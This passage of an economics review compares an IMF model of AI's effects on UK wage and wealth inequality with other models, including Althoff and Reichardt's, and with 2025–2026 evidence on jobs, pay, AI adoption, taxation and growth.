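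In one of the paper's illustrations, there are as many builders as displaced workers, and both groups start on the same pay. By the time AI has taken over the displaced workers' old tasks, the builders earn three times as much as they do. Retraining would move people into the better-paid group, but it would not narrow the pay gap while AI is still taking over those tasks, because the gap then depends only on how productive AI is and how it is made.

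A tax on the builders could compensate everyone who loses. The rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living rises at first and can later fall as the builders grow richer, but the rate needed to share the gains equally has to keep rising. When a single company controls AI, its profits are too small at first to pay for compensation but can eventually cover all of it.

None of this lowers output, because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work just as much when taxes rise. The IMF model makes the same assumption about work but taxes capital, the one thing households can choose to supply less of. The difference in lost output therefore comes largely from what each model allows people to change. Jackson and Kanik also leave out capital, so their plan does not address the wealth gap at the centre of the 2025 paper.

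In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) favour either a basic income funded by capital taxes, as in the IMF experiment, or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to a share of capital income but does not let them sell that right. The second option would narrow the gap in ownership itself, whereas the 15 percent tax leaves most of that gap in place. But they do not model how people decide to save, so they cannot estimate how much either policy would reduce output. Forcing companies to hand over shares could discourage investment much as a tax does.

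The case for taxing capital becomes stronger if AI replaces nearly all human work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that a progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to limit inequality. Such a tax would also do more damage than it would today, because lower saving would permanently slow growth, and countries would have to coordinate to stop owners from moving their capital abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as wages disappear, and would tax AI capital directly only once AI systems themselves absorbed a growing share of resources. The IMF's extended model describes a much less extreme future, in which workers still receive almost half of national income after AI.

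## How the predictions compare with other models and with the evidence

"AI Adoption and Inequality" predicts that high earners' wages will fall relative to other people's, that wealth will become more concentrated, and that firms will adopt AI fastest where pay is high. Surveys from 2026 support the adoption prediction fairly well. The evidence on wages is mixed, and the clearest change in employment affects young people starting their careers, not high earners. The wealth prediction is still largely untested.

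### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations

In the model, exposed workers keep their jobs and earn less. In US payroll data, the adjustment has come through employment, not base pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 percent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other occupations had grown by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. This was mostly because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

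This doesn't look much like a fall in high earners' wages. A 23-year-old programmer may be heading for a high income but usually doesn't have one yet. A wage Gini would also miss part of the harm, because people who aren't hired have no wage to count.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers. This supports the IMF's approach, because the complementarity score is meant to capture the same distinction, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues based theirs on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude.

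They describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. The review also uses the same 2021 exposure index as the IMF paper to show that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of American workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. It also describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records and found that AI had changed how people spent their time at work but had not yet affected their earnings, hours or employment. The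 Danish study is the most relevant of this evidence to the model because it measures earnings.

British data are also hard to interpret. Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, compared 26 occupations and found that job adverts had fallen most in the most exposed ones, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* found that employment in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had grown between 1.7 and 6.1 percent faster since ChatGPT's release than in one at the 10th. Both can be true, since adverts reflect new hiring and employment figures include everyone already in a job. Serôdio doesn't attribute the faster growth to AI, because exposed occupations were also growing faster before ChatGPT. He attributes much of the decline in less exposed work, such as bricklaying, to planning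 restrictions and high costs.

Pay in Britain has moved in the direction the paper predicts, but the timing makes AI an unlikely cause. According to TechRound, the Centre for British Progress found that wages since 2019 had grown more slowly in jobs highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. Even in late 2023, only about 12 percent of British firms with ten or more employees told the ONS that they used AI. Increases in the minimum wage, which mostly help people in less exposed jobs, could have produced the same pattern.

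The evidence supports the paper's premise about who is exposed to AI better than its claim about how exposure affects pay. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a newer index built for British jobs and also finds that the most exposed roles are in high-skilled scientific and technical professions. It rates only 13 percent of jobs as highly exposed and none as fully exposed.

### Another route to lower wage inequality

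Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also predict that AI will narrow wage inequality, but for a different reason. In their model of the American economy, AI can automate a task, make a person faster at it, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. Simplification lets less-skilled workers compete for jobs they previously lacked the skills to do, which lowers the relative pay of those jobs.

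They estimated the model from the work histories of Americans in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. In the model, workers differ in five kinds of skill, learn on the job and can change occupation at a cost equivalent to a 29 percent loss of wages. They used language models to rate how far AI could automate, speed up or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The main measure of inequality is the 90–10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th. It falls by 13 percent under slow progress, 24 percent under moderate progress and 33 percent under rapid progress.

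| | Rockall and colleagues, baseline | Althoff and Reichardt, moderate progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | UK | US |
| Can workers change occupation? | No | Yes |
| Why wage inequality falls | AI takes over high earners' tasks | AI lowers the skill that tasks require |
| Wage inequality | Gini −1.73 p.p. | 90–10 ratio −24% |
| Mean wages | +0.2% | +28% |
| Wealth inequality | Gini +7.18 p.p. | Not modelled |

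Both models predict that AI will reduce wage inequality, but their explanations conflict, which weakens the American model's support for the IMF result. In the IMF paper's baseline, automation alone reduces wage inequality. When Althoff and Reichardt removed simplification from the American model and kept automation and faster work, wage inequality rose slightly.

The difference in average wages comes largely from what each model includes. Most of the 28 percent gain in the American model comes from AI making workers faster, which the UK baseline leaves out. Workers in the American model also spend everything they earn, so it cannot show part of the gain going to savers through a higher return on wealth. Less-skilled workers have been slower to take up AI, and when Althoff and Reichardt added an adoption cost estimated from current use, the average wage gain shrank to 0.3 percent, though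 the 90–10 ratio still fell by 15 percent.

Some experiments support simplification. In a call centre study described in the SIEPR review, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by 30 percent among novice and less-skilled staff, while the best agents did not improve. But in Kenya, less-skilled entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with an AI assistant than without one. If AI makes skilled work easier to enter, firms should also be more willing to hire beginners, yet in the ADP data they are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. These early data can't rule out the long-run result, but they don't yet show simplification happening.

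### Capital income and wealth

Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, has publicly raised the paper's central concern. In October 2026, The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) summarised her as warning that AI could tilt the economy from labour towards capital. Three days later she wrote that AI "may raise growth, but it could also reduce labor income, increase inequality", and shrink the tax base. These warnings are about the future, but the same article says that AI has had no apparent effect on the job market so far.

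Her comments on pay are further from the paper's results. In January, Fortune (2026) reported her argument that rising wages at the top could spill over to people on lower incomes. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that in October she expected AI to have a positive net effect on jobs, but noted that many of the new ones would be in services, which "don't pay a lot". Her example was young people serving coffee who would once have gone into routine professional work, a move the IMF model does not allow.

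A falling labour share would not by itself confirm the prediction, because AI is only one of several things that can lower it. Changes in wealth statistics are similarly hard to attribute to AI, especially in Britain, where the response to the household survey has been poor. The ONS is looking to develop separate economic accounts for AI by March 2027, which may help to show AI's share of capital and output.

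Financial markets offer earlier but less reliable evidence. Serôdio cites an estimate that investors in US shares have, since late 2022, priced in a permanent 30.5 percent rise in software engineers' productivity. Higher share prices make existing owners richer, which widens the wealth gap. But in the model, wealth inequality rises because capital earns more income each year, and when share prices rise faster than profits, new buyers earn a lower yearly return. Share prices could also fall. Georgieva lists disappointing revenue at AI companies as a possible cause, and a fall would erase some of the increase in wealth at the top.

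The evidence is better for the first step in the model, in which AI increases the demand for capital. According to Georgieva, the largest data centre companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1 percent two years ago to 10 percent in October 2026. Serôdio describes a study of about 12,000 European firms in which AI adoption raised output per worker by about 4 percent, through investment instead of job cuts. This fits the model's claim that most of the extra output comes from additional capital. However, the same firms also paid higher wages on average. Neither the bond figures nor the study shows whether the return on capital will stay higher once saving has had time to respond.

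### Who uses AI at work

The extended model predicts the most adoption where workers are both highly exposed and well paid. A poll of 4,000 British and American workers found a similar pattern. More than 60 percent of the best-paid used AI daily, compared with 16 percent of lower earners, according to the Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*. Focaldata (2026), which ran the poll in February and March, found that under 20 percent of all workers used AI daily, so the best-paid group must be small.

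AI use differed mainly between occupations. Junior and senior lawyers used AI at similar rates, as did junior and senior accountants, but both professions used it far more than lower-paid occupations in the same industries. This fits a model in which firms decide for each occupation whether to adopt AI.

In a larger American survey, exposure scores explained only 5 to 53 percent of the variation in generative AI use across occupations, depending on the score. The survey, reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), covered roughly 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. In the last round, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four rounds, rates ranged from 5 percent among animal caretakers to 87 percent among computer and information research scientists.

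Clerical and administrative workers tended to use AI less than their exposure would suggest. One possible explanation, from the extended model, is that firms save less money by replacing a low-paid worker's tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest others, including weaker technology skills and rules on data privacy. Their survey doesn't report AI use by pay, so it can't be used to test the model's explanation against theirs.

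The gap in AI use between higher- and lower-paid workers may not last. Fan and Nguyen measured how concentrated the value of AI use is in a few occupations, on a scale where 1 means a small group of professionals accounts for virtually all of it. Developing economies score close to 1, but high-income countries average 0.4 to 0.5, and in many of them the figure is falling.

More importantly, adoption in the model means that capital takes over a worker's tasks, while surveys mostly record people using AI to help with their own work. If a lawyer uses AI every day and gets more done, her pay could rise. According to US Census Bureau figures reported by AEI, an American think tank, 53 percent of AI users with incomes above $150,000 felt that it made them more productive, compared with 30 percent of those with incomes below $25,000. High use among the well paid could therefore widen the wage gap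 rather than narrow it, as the model predicts.

Firms report little displacement so far. The ONS found that by June 2026, 35 percent of British firms with ten or more employees used AI, but only a tenth of those used it extensively. Among firms using AI to improve their operations, 63 percent reported no change in headcount, 6 percent a reduction and 1 percent an increase. The question covered headcount but not pay, so the answers provide little information about workers who lose tasks but keep their jobs.

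### The size of the shock

The output gains average about 0.3 percent a year in the baseline model and 0.55 percent in the extended one over the 34 years from 2014 to 2048. In October 2026, Georgieva put the possible boost to global growth at about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. The IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026) had put it at "up to 0.8 percentage points" in February. An economy growing half a point faster each year would achieve the baseline model's entire gain in about 20 years.

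Althoff and Reichardt cite a survey in which economists expected moderate AI progress to raise annual growth from 2.4 to 2.9 percent. At that rate, output after 25 years would be about 13 percent higher than without AI, a gain between the two IMF results. AI experts' forecasts imply nearly four times as much extra growth.

These comparisons are rough because the IMF's growth estimates cover the whole world, not just the UK, and "AI Adoption and Inequality" compares steady states without giving a yearly path. Most of the gain could come early, or only after firms have spent years reorganising.

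The source of the growth matters more for inequality than its speed. Total factor productivity rises by only 1.4 percent in the baseline model over the whole adjustment. Serôdio cites a 2025 IMF estimate of a 1.1 percent gain in Europe over the medium term alone, so the model's productivity gain may be too small. But extra productivity leaves both Gini coefficients in the model unchanged, so faster growth would not show that the paper's inequality figures are too low. They would be too low only if AI raised the capital share by more than Rockall and colleagues assumed, which the growth forecasts don't cover.

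### Would the results hold in the United States?

The exposure pattern behind the wage result also appears in the United States. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, reports that better-paid Americans are more exposed to AI, but notes that this depends on how people use it.

In the data that Cazzaniga and colleagues published in 2024, however, complementarity keeps rising towards the top of the American income distribution but levels off in the UK. The highest-paid Americans would therefore get more help from AI, relative to the tasks they lost, than the highest-paid Britons. Complementarity already removes nearly all of the fall in the UK wage Gini, so a somewhat stronger effect at the top could turn the fall into a rise. An American version of the model would probably show a smaller drop in wage inequality than the British one,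 or none.

The effect on wealth inequality could be larger in the United States than in the UK. Between 1980 and 2014, the capital share rose by 8.3 percentage points in the American data that Moll and colleagues used, compared with 5.5 points in the UK, although the American figure covers only companies outside finance. Repeating the IMF exercise with American data would probably mean assuming a bigger shock, and the predicted rise in wealth inequality depends mainly on the size of that shock.

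American workers also use AI more. The ONS cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found 43 percent of American workers using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36 percent in the UK. In the Focaldata poll, more British managers thought AI would reduce their staff numbers over the next year (25 percent) than increase them (16 percent), while more American managers expected an increase (28 percent) than a reduction (22 percent).

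The IMF model does not include simplification, so the closer comparison is with Althoff and Reichardt's run without it, in which American wage inequality rises slightly. The large fall in inequality that they predict comes from simplification.
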